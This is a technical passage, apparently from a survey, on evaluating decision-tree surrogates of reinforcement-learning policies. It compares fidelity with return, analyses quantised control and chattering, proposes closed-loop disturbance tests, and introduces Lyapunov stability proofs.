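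A grid covers the whole state space evenly, including situations that neither policy normally reaches. For the discrete balancing task, Dahlin and colleagues used ten values for each of the four state variables, or 10,000 states. The grid included carts near the end of the track and poles leaning up to 12 degrees, whereas every episode starts near the centre with the pole almost upright. They suggest that this mismatch may be why neither fidelity measure clearly tracked return for the soft trees. The grid's range of cart velocities, −0.05 to 0.05, was also too narrow. A single push in the standard simulation changes the velocity by about 0.2, so a cart within that range leaves it at the next step.

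Grids become impractical as the number of state variables grows. Ten values for each of the half-cheetah robot's 17 variables would give 10¹⁷ states. To generate training data, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead group the states that the teacher visits into clusters, choose cluster centres with equal probability and add random noise. This covers states near the teacher's paths and prevents the most common situations from dominating. An evaluator could sample test states in the same way.

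### Why counting disagreements misleads

In most tasks, some disagreements are harmless and others are fatal, but an agreement score counts them equally. Bastani and colleagues measure the cost of each disagreement instead. With V_t and Q_t for the teacher's value functions at step t, the loss from the surrogate's action is

ℓ_t(s) = V_t(s) − Q_t(s, π̂(s))

which is zero if the action is as good as the teacher's. Their lemma, already described in words, is that these losses add up to the gap in return:

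Σ E[ℓ_t(s_t)] = teacher's expected return − surrogate's expected return

The sum runs over the T steps of an episode, and the expectation is over the states that the surrogate reaches.

The proof is short. Q_t(s, a) is the reward in s plus the expected value of V_{t+1} in the next state. The expected loss at step t is therefore E[V_t(s_t)] − E[R(s_t)] − E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})], where R is the reward. When these terms are added up, each V_{t+1} cancels against the first term of the next step. Only V_0(s_0), the teacher's expected return from the start, remains, minus the sum of the surrogate's expected rewards. (The paper's appendix misprints a factor of T as 1/T in this proof, but the lemma is correct.)

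Adding numbers to the corridor example shows how badly a simple count can fail. Positions run from −9 to 9, the start is at 0 and the limit is 30 steps. Taking an exit below position −8 earns 30 points, and reaching position 9 earns 29.5. The teacher walks left to −8 and steps down. At position 9, it can only move right.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the surrogate's own states | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
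| Agreement in the teacher's states | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Agreement over the whole corridor | 17 of 19 | 1 of 19 |
| Return (teacher: 30) | 0 | 29.5 |

Whichever states the evaluator tests, the policy with fewer errors performs worse. The lemma explains why. On its own path, the left-going policy disagrees with the teacher once, at −8, and that disagreement loses all 30 points. The right-going policy disagrees nine times on its path. The first eight lose nothing, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the exit in time. The ninth, the step from 8 to 9, loses half a point.

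VIPER's training weights would not correct the ranking in this example, because they depend on the worst available action, not the one the surrogate takes. Stepping down anywhere along the way except at the exit ends the episode with no reward, so every position where the policies make mistakes on their own paths has the same weight of 30, and the weighted count still favours the left-going policy. Unlike VIPER, an evaluator already has the finished surrogate, so it can use the exact loss.

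The lemma's exact loss assumes the teacher's true value function, but a trained network provides only an estimate, which may be poor in states the teacher rarely visits. With a simulator, the evaluator can check this estimate by running pairs of episodes from the same state. In one episode, the surrogate chooses the first action and the teacher takes over, and in the other, the teacher acts throughout. The average difference in return over many such pairs estimates the loss.

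### Closer copies with lower returns

The same reversal occurs in real experiments. *ReShap* distilled a lunar lander network trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values, into two surrogates. The decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of states but achieved only 45.6% of the network's return, while logistic regression matched the network in only 73.0% of states and achieved 198.4% of its return.

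*ReShap* does not report how many test episodes these returns come from or how much they varied, so part of the gap could be chance. It describes this teacher as one of the weaker ones but does not give its return in points. Good controllers seldom average more than about 300 points on the lunar lander task, which Gymnasium counts as solved at 200. If the logistic regression averaged at most 300, the percentages imply that the teacher averaged at most about 150. Copying such a teacher more closely also means copying more of its mistakes. Neither surrogate outperformed the strongest of the three lunar lander teachers. Logistic regression kept 99.1% of that teacher's return and the tree kept 81.8%.

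*ReShap* concludes that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary diagnostic. That is reasonable if the surrogate will control the lander. But *ReShap* also presents its surrogates as reflecting the original agent's behaviour, and a surrogate that earns twice its teacher's return must behave differently in ways that matter. The tree reflects the agent's behaviour better than the other surrogate does, although it still differs from the network in more than a fifth of states.

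Continuous tasks show a similar pattern. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared their method, ORCAID, with ordinary decision trees and two rule-based models, Cubist and RuleFit, on nine tasks. Cubist gives each rule its own linear formula, while RuleFit combines the rules in a single linear model. Each figure below is an average over nine runs, three surrogates for each of three teachers.

| Task | Surrogate | MSE (× 10⁻³) | Return (% of teacher's) |
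|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Decision tree | 56 | 17 |
| Hopper | RuleFit | 77 | 85 |
| Lunar lander | Decision tree | 102 | 39 |
| Lunar lander | RuleFit | 100 | 79 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | Cubist | 12 | 69 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | ORCAID | 12 | 103 |
| Single pendulum on a cart | Cubist, one rule | 17 | 101 |
| Single pendulum on a cart | Cubist, two rules | 12 | 63 |

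On the hopper, the tree matched the teacher more closely than RuleFit did, but its return was only a fifth of RuleFit's. On the single pendulum, the continuous balancing task, adding a second rule to Cubist reduced its error by almost a third, but its return fell from 101% to 63%. With ten rules, the error fell further and the return recovered to 98%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute such mismatches to drift, in which small deviations compound and take the surrogate onto a different path. One rule may also have done so well because a single linear formula has no boundary at which the force can jump.

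Large differences in error are more informative. On the double pendulum, the two surrogates with errors of 12 earned 69% and 103% of the teacher's return, while the two with errors above 40 earned 5% and 7%. In Dahlin and colleagues' car-racing experiments, kernel machines, which classify a frame by its similarity to stored examples, were essentially unusable when they agreed with the network on 60% of frames or fewer. A very poor fidelity score is a warning even when the surrogate is meant to replace its teacher, but a small difference in fidelity is not a reason to prefer one surrogate over another.

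### Training for closeness or for return

A surrogate can be trained to match its teacher closely, to earn a high return, or to do a mixture of both. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues designed ORCAID mainly to match the teacher. It chooses each split of its tree to minimise the squared error of the linear formulas on the two sides. It uses return only in the outer loop, which adds data from the surrogate's own episodes and stops if the average return falls. On the nine tasks, ORCAID kept between 78% and 103% of the teacher's return, while ordinary trees with a similar loop kept between 5% and 99%. Closeness is therefore a workable training target if the model is flexible enough to match the teacher closely.

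A small model often cannot match its teacher in every state, so it matters which states it gets wrong. Suppose a leaf covers ten states. In seven of them the teacher pushes left, and pushing right would lose 0.1 points in each. In the other three the teacher pushes right, and pushing left would lose 10 points in each. A tree trained for agreement chooses left, which matches the teacher in 70% of the states but loses 30 points in total. A policy improvement criterion instead chooses the action with the highest total advantage, where the advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), the negative of the loss in the lemma. It chooses right, which matches the teacher in only 30% of the states but loses 0.7 points in total.

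VIPER's weights have a similar purpose, and they help most when the tree has to be small. Bastani and colleagues report that VIPER needed 127 nodes to reach 20 of the 21 possible points in Pong, while unweighted DAgger needed 3,459.

Dispoto and colleagues combine both aims in a method called EXPLAIN, which fits a linear policy to a fixed set of recorded teacher episodes. It raises the surrogate's expected advantage and penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities. They derive this objective from a lower bound:

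surrogate's return − teacher's return ≥ A − γ / (2(1 − γ)³) · D²

Here A is the surrogate's expected advantage in the teacher's states, D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The second term accounts for the surrogate visiting different states from the teacher.

The bound is too loose to certify a typical surrogate. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000, while the largest possible discounted return is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.014, and a single state where the surrogate's action clearly differs from the teacher's pushes D above that. EXPLAIN replaces the factor with an adjustable setting, so the evidence for the method is experimental. On the 100-action balancing task, adding the advantage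 term gave a higher mean return and a smaller spread than imitation alone, over six training runs. On the underpowered-car task, where small errors do little harm, imitation alone was enough. Dispoto and colleagues report no measure of agreement, so their results do not show whether the surrogate gained the extra return by matching its teacher less closely.

Deproost and colleagues' method trains the surrogate to match its teacher but uses value to decide where the surrogate needs more detail. It fits a linear formula in each region, calculates Q(s, π̂(s)) for the states far from the region's reference point, and places new reference points among the states with the lowest values. A low value can mean that the surrogate chose a bad action or that the state was already bad. Ranking states by V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)) would separate these cases and add regions where the surrogate's choice is at fault.

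### Choosing a measure for each claim

For the replacement claim, return is the main result, and the most useful fidelity measure is the loss V − Q in the states the surrogate visits. This measure shows where the surrogate loses return and which leaves to repair. Plain action agreement adds little, and a surrogate should not be penalized for improving on a weak teacher.

To support the claim that a surrogate explains its teacher, the evaluator should measure unweighted agreement, or MSE and R² for continuous actions, on new episodes run by the teacher, because those are the situations in which people will use the surrogate to understand the teacher. The evaluator should also report a separate score for high-stakes states, where the worst action would greatly reduce future reward, because routine states can otherwise hide errors in the decisions that readers care about most. If people will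 consult the surrogate about unusual situations, the test should include some. Even perfect agreement may not be enough to explain the teacher's decisions.

The evaluator should also test the model that people will read. *ReShap* prints its trees cut down to three levels but calculates agreement and return for the full trees. The reported 78.0% agreement therefore does not apply to the printed tree, which probably matches the network less often.

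An average error is not enough to support the transfer claim, which needs a bound that holds throughout the region covered by the proof. On the continuous balancing task, an MSE of 0.01 over 10,000 states is possible even if, in two of them, the teacher pushes with the full 3 newtons in one direction and the surrogate pushes with 3 newtons in the other. Testing more states can reveal a larger gap, but it cannot rule one out between the tested states. Doing so requires a mathematical argument about how quickly both policies' actions can change from one state to the next.

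## Testing the surrogate in the control loop: oscillation, switching and disturbances

Fidelity scores compare the surrogate's actions with its teacher's one state at a time. In operation, each action also affects the next state, so a small recurring error can keep the system oscillating around its target indefinitely, even if the surrogate tracks its teacher closely and earns a perfect return. To detect this, an evaluator has to examine the trajectory and check how far the system strays from its target, how often the controller reverses, and how the system responds to disturbances.

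### Kinds of stability

A target is asymptotically stable if a system that starts near it stays near it and converges to it. Caltech's *Dynamic Behavior*, a companion page to a control textbook, defines the region of attraction as the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. For the balancing task, asymptotic stability means that a slightly tilted pole returns to upright and the cart comes to rest.

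Bounded stability, which control theorists often call practical stability, requires the state to come within a known distance of the target and stay there, though it can keep moving within that distance. Fagnani and Zampieri, in *Stabilizing quantized feedback with minimal information flow*, define it with a larger interval and a smaller one inside it. From any starting point in the larger interval, the state must reach the smaller one in finitely many steps and then remain there. A claim of bounded stability therefore needs both the range of starting points it covers and the range in which the state ends up.

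A system is bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stable if every bounded external input, such as a disturbance force of limited size, results in a bounded response in outputs such as the pole's angle. The bound on the output can be large, so BIBO stability alone does not guarantee that the pole stays within its failure limit.

A system that stays near its target without converging usually oscillates. Strictly, a limit cycle is an oscillation that repeats the same motion indefinitely, although many authors use the term for any sustained oscillation. Chattering is rapid switching of the control signal between opposed values. Bang-bang control uses only the most extreme actions available, and it need not involve chattering. For example, a controller that moves a cart to a new position as fast as possible accelerates fully and then brakes fully, so it switches only once.

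### A tree as a quantised controller

A tree with constant leaves is what control theorists call a quantised controller, because it outputs the same action for every state within a leaf. *Quantized control via locational optimization* studies controllers of the form u = k(q(x)), where k is the original control law and q replaces the state x with a representative value for its region. A regression tree does nearly the same thing, since each leaf outputs the average of the teacher's actions in its region. If the teacher is linear, this average equals the teacher's action at the region's average state, so the two constructions are the same.

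A system with one state variable is enough to show the consequences. Let the next state be

x′ = 1.2x + u

The target is x = 0. Without control, the distance from the target grows by 20% each step, much as a tilted pole falls faster the further it leans. The reward is 1 for each step with x between −1 and 1, and the episode ends if x leaves this range.

The teacher's rule is u = −x, so under its control x′ = 0.2x. The state's distance from zero shrinks by a factor of five at every step, so it converges to zero from any start. Suppose we fit a regression tree with a single split to the teacher's actions, with training states spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The best split is at zero, and the tree outputs the average of the teacher's actions on each side, which is −0.5 for positive x and +0.5 for negative x. Its mean squared error is 1/12 and the variance of the teacher's actions is 1/3, so R² is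 0.75.

From x = 1, the tree takes the state to 0.7, 0.34, −0.09, 0.39, −0.03, 0.46, 0.05 and −0.44. The state never leaves [−1, 1], so the tree earns the same perfect return as its teacher. The state enters [−0.5, 0.5] within two steps and stays there, but it never settles. From almost every start, it ends up alternating between a point within 0.1 of the target and a point between 0.38 and 0.5 away from it. This happens because even the tree's smallest push is large enough to move a nearby state away from the target again.

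This motion is bounded but not periodic. The system has a cycle between about +0.227 and −0.227, but any small displacement from it grows by 44% each time around, so the state leaves the cycle unless it starts exactly on it.

The tree also handles disturbances less well than the teacher. Suppose an outside force adds a number d to each new state. At x = 1, the teacher pushes back with a force of 1 and brings the state to 0.2 + d, so no sequence of disturbances of size up to 0.8 can drive the system out of [−1, 1]. The tree pushes back with only 0.5, because its leaf averages strong pushes near the edge with weak ones near the centre. The next state is 0.7 + d, so the tree can guarantee safety only against disturbances of size up to 0.3. Any tree whose leaves hold averages pushes less hard than its teacher in the most extreme states of each leaf, which are often the emergencies.

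More leaves reduce both problems. For trees with an even number of equally wide leaves, it is possible to calculate the results exactly:

| Controller | R² | Long-run range of x | Disturbance it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves | 0.75 | ±0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tree, 8 leaves | 0.984 | ±0.125 | 0.675 |
| Tree, 32 leaves | 0.999 | ±0.031 | 0.769 |
| Tree, 128 leaves | 0.99994 | ±0.008 | 0.792 |
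| Teacher | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

With 128 leaves, the maximum for a tree of depth seven, the oscillation would be negligible in most applications. Whether quantisation matters in practice therefore depends on how wide the leaves are near the target. A perfect return is possible in every row of the table.

### What quantised control can achieve

No finite number of leaves removes the oscillation entirely. If x converged to zero, the force u = x′ − 1.2x would also converge to zero. A tree has only finitely many outputs, so its output would have to be exactly zero from some step onwards. But with no force, x grows by 20% at every step, so it cannot converge to zero unless it lands on zero exactly, which happens only from rare starting states. A leaf with zero force around the target does not help, because the state drifts out of it.

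Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, proved more broadly that if a controller for an unstable linear system receives only quantised measurements of the state, no control strategy makes all trajectories converge to zero. Delchamps also found that ordinary linear feedback applied to quantised measurements makes the system behave chaotically, and that treating the quantisation error as random noise gives wrong predictions about the long-run motion. For the two-leaf tree, treating the error as noise predicts a typical distance from the target of about 0.3, which is nearly right. But it also predicts that the state spends about half its time at distances between 0.1 and 0.38, a region that the state in fact stops visiting. This is a reason to be careful with MSE, which ignores the order of the errors.

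Later work avoids the result by dropping one of its assumptions. Brockett and Liberzon (2000), in *Quantized Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems*, change the quantiser's sensitivity while the system runs. As Papadopoulos, Terraneo and colleagues (2017) explain in *Switched control for quantized feedback systems*, making the resolution finer and finer near the target restores asymptotic stability. A logarithmic quantiser, whose regions shrink in proportion to their distance from the target, also restores it, but only with infinitely many regions. Neither method applies directly to an ordinary tree, because its set of leaves is fixed and finite. *Robust Finite-time Stabilization of Linear Systems with Limited State Quantization* (2024) shows how to reach the target exactly with a finite, fixed quantiser, but its method combines a specially designed quantiser with a nonlinear feedback law.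 It also confirms that linear feedback with a finite, fixed quantiser gives only practical stability.

The logarithmic pattern is still useful for a finite tree. *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information* proves that, in a standard sense of stability, it is the coarsest pattern that can stabilise a linear system with a single input. Fagnani and Zampieri calculate how many levels it saves for systems of the form x′ = ax + u. By their formulas, a controller for the example needs 120 evenly spaced levels to bring every starting state in [−1, 1] to within 0.01 of the target in one step. With logarithmic spacing, 14 levels are enough if the controller may take up to seven steps, halving the distance each time. They also describe a controller for more unstable systems that needs very few levels and lets the state move chaotically until it enters the target range. The expected waiting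 time grows in proportion to the precision required.

A tree fitted by squared error will not usually find the logarithmic pattern. Errors near the target are small in absolute terms, so splitting there does little to reduce the squared error, even though those splits determine how closely the system settles. An evaluator who sees a large oscillation should check the leaves around the target before concluding that the tree needs to be deeper everywhere.

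The convergence theorem concerns unstable systems. If a system returns to its target without help, a tree can output zero near the target and let it settle. But quantisation can cause oscillation even in a system that is not unstable, if the controller has to cancel a constant disturbance that falls between two of its output levels. Papadopoulos and colleagues simulate a system that adds up its inputs, with a disturbance of 1.2 and a controller that can output only whole numbers. An output of −1 makes the error drift upwards and −2 makes it drift downwards, so the controller ends up switching and the rounded error swings between −1 and 1. A cart on a slightly sloping track would pose the same problem for a tree.

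### A tree that balances the pole without settling

Al-Tamari and Kadour studied this effect on the continuous balancing task. They trained their teacher with TD3, which learns two value estimates and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating the value of its actions. The reward did not penalize force, and the teacher reached the maximum return of 1,000 while holding the pole almost vertical with little cart movement.

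They then fitted their depth-seven tree to episodes with noise added to the teacher's actions, and to extra data from the start of each episode, where instability was a concern. The tree also takes an input they call "pole urgency", which combines the pole's angle and angular velocity. A pole that leans right but is already swinging back has low urgency, so the tree can treat it differently from one that is still falling. This resembles a proportional-derivative controller, a standard industrial design whose output depends on the current error and how fast it is changing.

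The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes and earned the same reward as the teacher. But Al-Tamari and Kadour also plotted the angle and the force over time. Under the tree, the pole's angle had a distribution with two peaks, one on each side of vertical, and the force switched direction rapidly, whereas the teacher's force was smooth. They warn that such switching could severely wear physical hardware. The difference in behavior despite equal reward supports their argument that validation has to go beyond reward.

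Their specific findings are less secure. They report that the pole oscillates between about −0.5 and +0.5 radians, and in the next sentence that the deviation stays strictly within the failure limit of ±0.209 radians. These cannot both be true. A pole that reached 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, would have ended the episode, so the 50 completed episodes suggest that the figure of 0.5 is wrong. The oscillation uses about 4% of the permitted range if the true value is 0.5 degrees, and about a quarter if it is 0.05 radians. An engineer would regard these as very different controllers, and the paper gives no other figure for the maximum deviation that could show which value is correct.

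Al-Tamari and Kadour also state that the oscillation "mathematically proves" BIBO stability. A simulation cannot prove this, because the definition covers every bounded input and they tested the tree without any deliberate disturbance. The claim is also too strong for any controller of this kind, because the force on the cart cannot exceed 3 newtons, and a sufficiently strong but still bounded disturbance will overpower it and knock the pole over. The two-leaf tree has the same limit, since disturbances of just over 1/3 can drive its state away from zero without bound if they come in the wrong order. One could hope to prove that the pole's angle stays within a stated range for all disturbances up to a stated size, but this requires a Lyapunov argument or a similar method. Fifty undisturbed successes are much weaker evidence and do not even exclude a 5% failure rate under the test conditions.

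The term "limit cycle" also needs more support. One would expect a histogram with two peaks if the pole swings back and forth and slows at each end. But the peaks could also come from a pole that stays on one side for a long time before crossing to the other, or from episodes that settle at different angles. A histogram doesn't show the order of the measurements, so only a plot of angle against time could distinguish these cases.

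Al-Tamari and Kadour define several useful metrics, including the switching rate, the MSE, R² and the number of leaves, but do not report their values. They describe the results only through plots and phrases such as "high-frequency". One control step of the simulation lasts 0.04 seconds, so a tree that reversed at every step would do so 25 times a second, and one that reversed at every tenth step would do so 2.5 times a second. A motor might tolerate only the lower rate.

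The paper attributes the switching to the discrete outputs of decision trees in general. Discrete outputs rule out exact convergence, but a tree can still use small pushes. In the one-dimensional example, a tree with 128 leaves switches direction about as often as one with two leaves, but its pushes near the target are 64 times smaller. If the pole's controller does alternate between strong forces, the more likely cause is that few of its leaves cover the region around upright, perhaps because the noisy training data emphasised recoveries. A plot of the leaf values near upright would show whether this is so.

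### Teachers that switch between extremes

A surrogate that chatters may be copying the original policy correctly, because many neural networks also chatter. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) investigates why policies that can choose any force within a range so often choose the largest one.

Their explanation comes from optimal control. They consider a system in which the action a, a number between −1 and 1, has a linear effect on how the state changes, and a reward that depends on the state minus a cost c(a). At each moment, the optimal action maximises λa − c(a), where λ is the rate at which pushing in the positive direction increases future reward. The result depends on the cost:

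- If actions are free, the expression is a straight line in a, so its maximum is at one end. The best action is 1 when λ is positive and −1 when λ is negative, however small λ is.
- If the cost is |a|, as with fuel, the best action is 0 when λ is between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise.
- If the cost is a², as with energy, the best action is λ/2 up to the limits, which varies smoothly.

When the reward does not penalise actions and λ is exactly zero, every action is equally good. This is probably usual in the balancing task. While the pole is safely near upright, a slightly better or worse push does not change how long it stays up, so smooth and abrupt control earn the same reward. Al-Tamari and Kadour's teacher acted smoothly, but a different training run with the same reward could have produced one that chatters.

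Seyde and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots and other standard tasks by restricting policies to the two extreme values of each action. Across four learning algorithms, the restricted policies generally performed about as well as the unrestricted ones. The unrestricted policies also chose mostly extreme actions on several tasks, including walking and spinning an object with a finger. The results differed on a task in which the controller swings a pole up and then balances it, because the reward penalizes force. The unrestricted policy used extreme forces for the swing and forces near zero for balancing. The restricted policy could also balance the pole, but it kept incurring penalties for forces it did not need.

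In one experiment, they trained an unrestricted teacher and then distilled it into two students, one that could choose any action and one that could choose only extremes. The students performed similarly on every task except a walking humanoid. The restricted student kept most of the teacher's return, even though it is about as crude as a quantised surrogate can be.

An evaluator should compare the surrogate's switching rate with the teacher's instead of assuming that the right rate is zero. If the teacher chatters, a surrogate that chatters explains it correctly, and a smooth one would mislead the reader. If only the surrogate chatters, as in Al-Tamari and Kadour's experiment, a reader could wrongly conclude that the teacher jerks the cart back and forth. If the surrogate will replace the teacher, the hardware must be able to tolerate the chattering, whatever its origin. Bang-bang control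 may be optimal under a reward that ignores gearbox wear and still ruin the gearbox.

Seyde and colleagues similarly conclude that benchmark return is not enough to compare algorithms intended for real systems, because maximising it can exploit quirks of the simulation and the task.

### What to measure

The evaluator should run both policies from the same start states and record the state and the action at every step. Three measures then describe their normal operation:

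- The maximum deviation is the largest distance from the target after an initial settling period. It should be given in the same units as the failure limit, together with the length of the settling period, and for the worst episode as well as the average.
- The switching rate is the number of times per second that the force changes direction. This count treats tiny reversals like violent ones and misses jumps between a weak and a strong push in the same direction. The average change in force from one step to the next, (1/T) Σ |u_t − u_{t−1}|, covers both cases.
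- Control effort is the average of u², which indicates how hard the controller works to keep the system where it is.

To test how the surrogate handles disturbances, the evaluator can push the system once and measure how long it takes to recover, or apply a constant force and see where it settles. The evaluator can then increase the force until the controller fails. Delays, noisy sensors and slower updates are also worth testing separately, because a simulation usually lets the controller see the exact state and act on it immediately, while real sensors and motors do not.

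These tests reveal differences between the two example controllers that would not be visible in an undisturbed return. Every run below with a failure starts at x = 0.1.

| Test | Teacher | Tree with 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Return without disturbances | Perfect | Perfect |
| Maximum deviation after settling | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of steps on which the push reverses | 0% | About 60% |
| Size of the push after settling | 0 | 0.5 |
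| Sensor errors of up to 0.1 | Stays within 0.125 | Stays within 0.62 |
| Constant disturbance of 0.4 | Settles at 0.5 | Fails at step 6 |
| Controller updates only every second step | Converges | Fails at step 26 |
| Actions arrive one step late | Oscillates within 0.112 | Fails at step 16 |

The last row also shows a weakness in the teacher. With a delay of one step, its oscillations neither grow nor die down, so a slightly longer delay or a stronger response would make them grow. A surrogate that copied this teacher perfectly would have the same weakness, so the tests should include the teacher even if only the surrogate will be deployed.

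Seyde and colleagues ran tests of this kind and found less cause for concern. They exposed restricted and unrestricted policies to delayed, noisy, frozen and missing sensor signals and to slower updates. Both types of policy lost about the same amount of performance, measured over 40 trajectories. They suggest this is probably because a robot's limbs cannot change speed instantly, so its body smooths out abrupt forces. The one-dimensional system has no such inertia and its steps are long, so it exaggerates the harm that a coarse controller does. Seyde and colleagues' tests, however, were all simulations and measured task reward, not wear. Whether abrupt control is harmful depends on the system, which is a reason to run the tests instead of relying on either result.

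Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, give an example of a more practical evaluation. They trained neural networks to choose gears for an automatic transmission, distilled them into trees and converted the trees into look-up tables, a format that car engineers already use. The training reward combined fuel use with deviation from a prescribed speed, but for the evaluation they used two measures from the car industry, fuel economy over a standard driving cycle and the number of speed faults. A speed fault is a period of more than a second in which the car is outside the permitted speed band, and the test procedure tolerates at most ten.

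On the driving cycle used for training, one network achieved 46.5 miles per gallon with eight faults. Its depth-three tree achieved 40.9 with no faults, and the existing controller achieved 38.8 with eight faults. The tree's fuel economy was 12% lower than the network's, but it followed the prescribed speed more accurately, a trade-off that a single combined score would conceal. The two measures also have to be read together because a car can save fuel by failing to keep up with the prescribed speed. Laflamme and colleagues therefore excluded trees with more than ten faults from their main fuel-economy comparison.

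The time plots showed that both the network and the tree changed gear far more often than the existing controller, which neither measure covered. Laflamme and colleagues explain that their reward did not include comfort or wear, so nothing discouraged frequent shifts. The surrogate's rapid switching was faithful to its teacher, and both would probably annoy a driver. Laflamme and colleagues do not report the number of shifts, although it would have been easy to count.

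They also tested the policies on ten other driving cycles. Trees of depth six generalised about as well as the networks, while those of depth three had lower fuel economy and more variable results. They then put one look-up table back into the original simulation, where the controller updates every 2 milliseconds rather than every half second, as in training. This check is valuable because the shorter interval lets the controller switch up to 250 times as often.

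One entry in the table was odd. At speeds above 39.5 km/h with light pressure on the accelerator, it selected eighth gear at most engine speeds but fifth gear above 3,667 revolutions per minute. In the simulated drive, the tree shifted down to fifth while the network and the existing controller both stayed in eighth. Laflamme and colleagues suggest that an engineer could change the entry to eighth gear and test whether this helps. Time-domain testing and readability support each other here, because the plot reveals the unusual shift and an engineer can then find the rule that caused it in the table.

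### Reducing oscillation and switching

If the tree must keep constant outputs, the simplest remedy is to use smaller leaves near the target. This reduces the oscillation without changing how the tree works, but each split adds another rule to read. The switching rate also stays about the same, because the controller still has to push one way and then the other.

Linear leaves address the cause. In the one-dimensional example, a single leaf with the formula u = −x reproduces the teacher exactly. An imperfect formula can also work, since with u = −kx the state converges for any k between 0.2 and 2.2. If the fit adds a small constant error c, the state still settles, but slightly off target, at c/(k − 0.2). Problems can remain if a boundary between leaves passes through or near the target, because the force may jump there. An evaluator should check which leaf contains the target and whether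 that leaf's formula stabilises the system by itself.

Linear leaves make the model more complex and slower to fit. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that training on the half-cheetah robot took about 30 minutes for ORCAID, their method with linear leaves, and 15 seconds for an ordinary tree. For the underpowered car, the times were 20 and 5 seconds. Two rules were enough to match the original policy's performance on the car, and one of them sets its acceleration to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's scaled position and v its scaled velocity. A reader can follow this rule, but not as easily as "accelerate left". Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured return, MSE and model size, so their results do not show directly how much linear leaves reduce oscillation or switching.

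Al-Tamari and Kadour propose, as future work, a low-pass filter on the tree's output to smooth out rapid changes in force. A simple version applies a weighted average of the previous force and the tree's new output. The filter leaves the tree's rules unchanged, but the rules alone no longer determine the force that the system receives, because it also depends on earlier outputs.

Filtering also delays the controller's response, and an unstable system may not tolerate the delay. If β is the weight of the new output in the example, even the teacher's loop is stable only when 1.2(1 − β) is less than 1, so β has to exceed 1/6. With a smaller β, the force would be smooth but the state would swing further and further from the target. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the closed-loop tests with the filter in place, including those with disturbances.

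A controller can also limit its own switching. Laflamme and colleagues suggest a maximum number of gear changes within a given period, which would be easy to explain to a driver or an inspector but could be harmful in an emergency that requires several quick changes. Papadopoulos and colleagues modify their controller so that it rounds its stored output whenever the measured error is zero. For suitable settings, this reduces the swing of the rounded error from 2 to 1 and adds very little computation. Their design is specific to their simple system, and they say it does not extend easily to more complex ones.

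Action penalties change the teacher instead of the surrogate. The designer reduces the reward for large forces or for large differences between successive forces, then retrains the network and distils it again. This is the natural remedy when the teacher itself chatters. If only the surrogate chatters, penalties may help little, because a tree without small outputs near the target cannot reproduce the teacher's small forces there.

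Penalties can also make the teacher worse at its task. Seyde and colleagues found that penalties led to smaller and smoother actions in a walking and a running robot, but made the gaits only slightly more robust and reduced the running robot's performance on the original reward. The effect was more severe when rewards were rare. In versions of the tasks that rewarded only near-success, the unrestricted policies learned to save effort by hardly moving and never discovered how to earn the reward. Policies restricted to extreme actions solved these tasks because they could not reduce their effort and so kept exploring.

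## Proving that the controlled system is stable

Closed-loop tests cover only the start states and disturbances that the evaluator tries, whereas a stability proof covers every state in a region. Such a proof usually relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls steadily as the system runs. Decision trees make these proofs harder because the control rule changes abruptly from leaf to leaf, and a tree with constant leaves usually cannot bring an unstable system to rest.

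### Lyapunov functions

Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, introduces the idea with a swinging pendulum that loses energy to friction. There is no simple formula for the pendulum's angle over time, but its total energy never rises and keeps draining away while it moves, so we can show that it comes to rest without predicting its path.

A Lyapunov function V generalises the energy. Let the closed loop, controller included, follow ds/dt = f(s), with the target at s = 0. In a region around the target, V must meet three conditions:

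1. V(0) = 0.
2. V(s) > 0 for every other state s.
3. dV/dt = ∇V(s)·f(s) < 0 for every other state s.

If the controller acts in discrete steps, the third condition becomes V(next state) < V(s). In the previous section's one-dimensional example, V = |x| meets this condition for the teacher, because each step takes x to 0.2x.

We can find start states that converge by looking at the level sets of V, the sets of states with V(s) ≤ ρ for some number ρ. Suppose a level set is bounded and V falls everywhere in it except at the target. A trajectory that starts inside cannot leave, because V would have to rise above ρ, so it converges to the target. The whole level set is therefore in the region of attraction. Tedrake's example is the system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x². Here dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴, which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0, so every trajectory that starts in this interval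 converges to 0.

It is not enough for V to fall throughout some region that is not a level set. The lecture slides *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction* warn against this mistake, using a mass on a spring that weakens as it stretches:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂

The slides give a function V that decreases wherever the position x₁ is between −√3 and √3. But a mass that starts at 1.7 with a velocity of 5 moves past √3 ≈ 1.73, where the spring pushes outwards, and never returns.

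### Searching with sums of squares

The proof still requires finding V and checking the conditions at infinitely many states. If V and f are polynomials, dV/dt is also a polynomial, and the task is to show that certain polynomials are never negative. Sum-of-squares optimisation does this by rewriting a polynomial as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². Finding such a form is a convex problem, which computers solve reliably, and the same problem can include the coefficients of V as unknowns.

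To prove the third condition only inside a level set, the solver looks for a multiplier λ(s), itself a sum of squares, such that

−dV/dt + λ(s)(V(s) − ρ) is a sum of squares.

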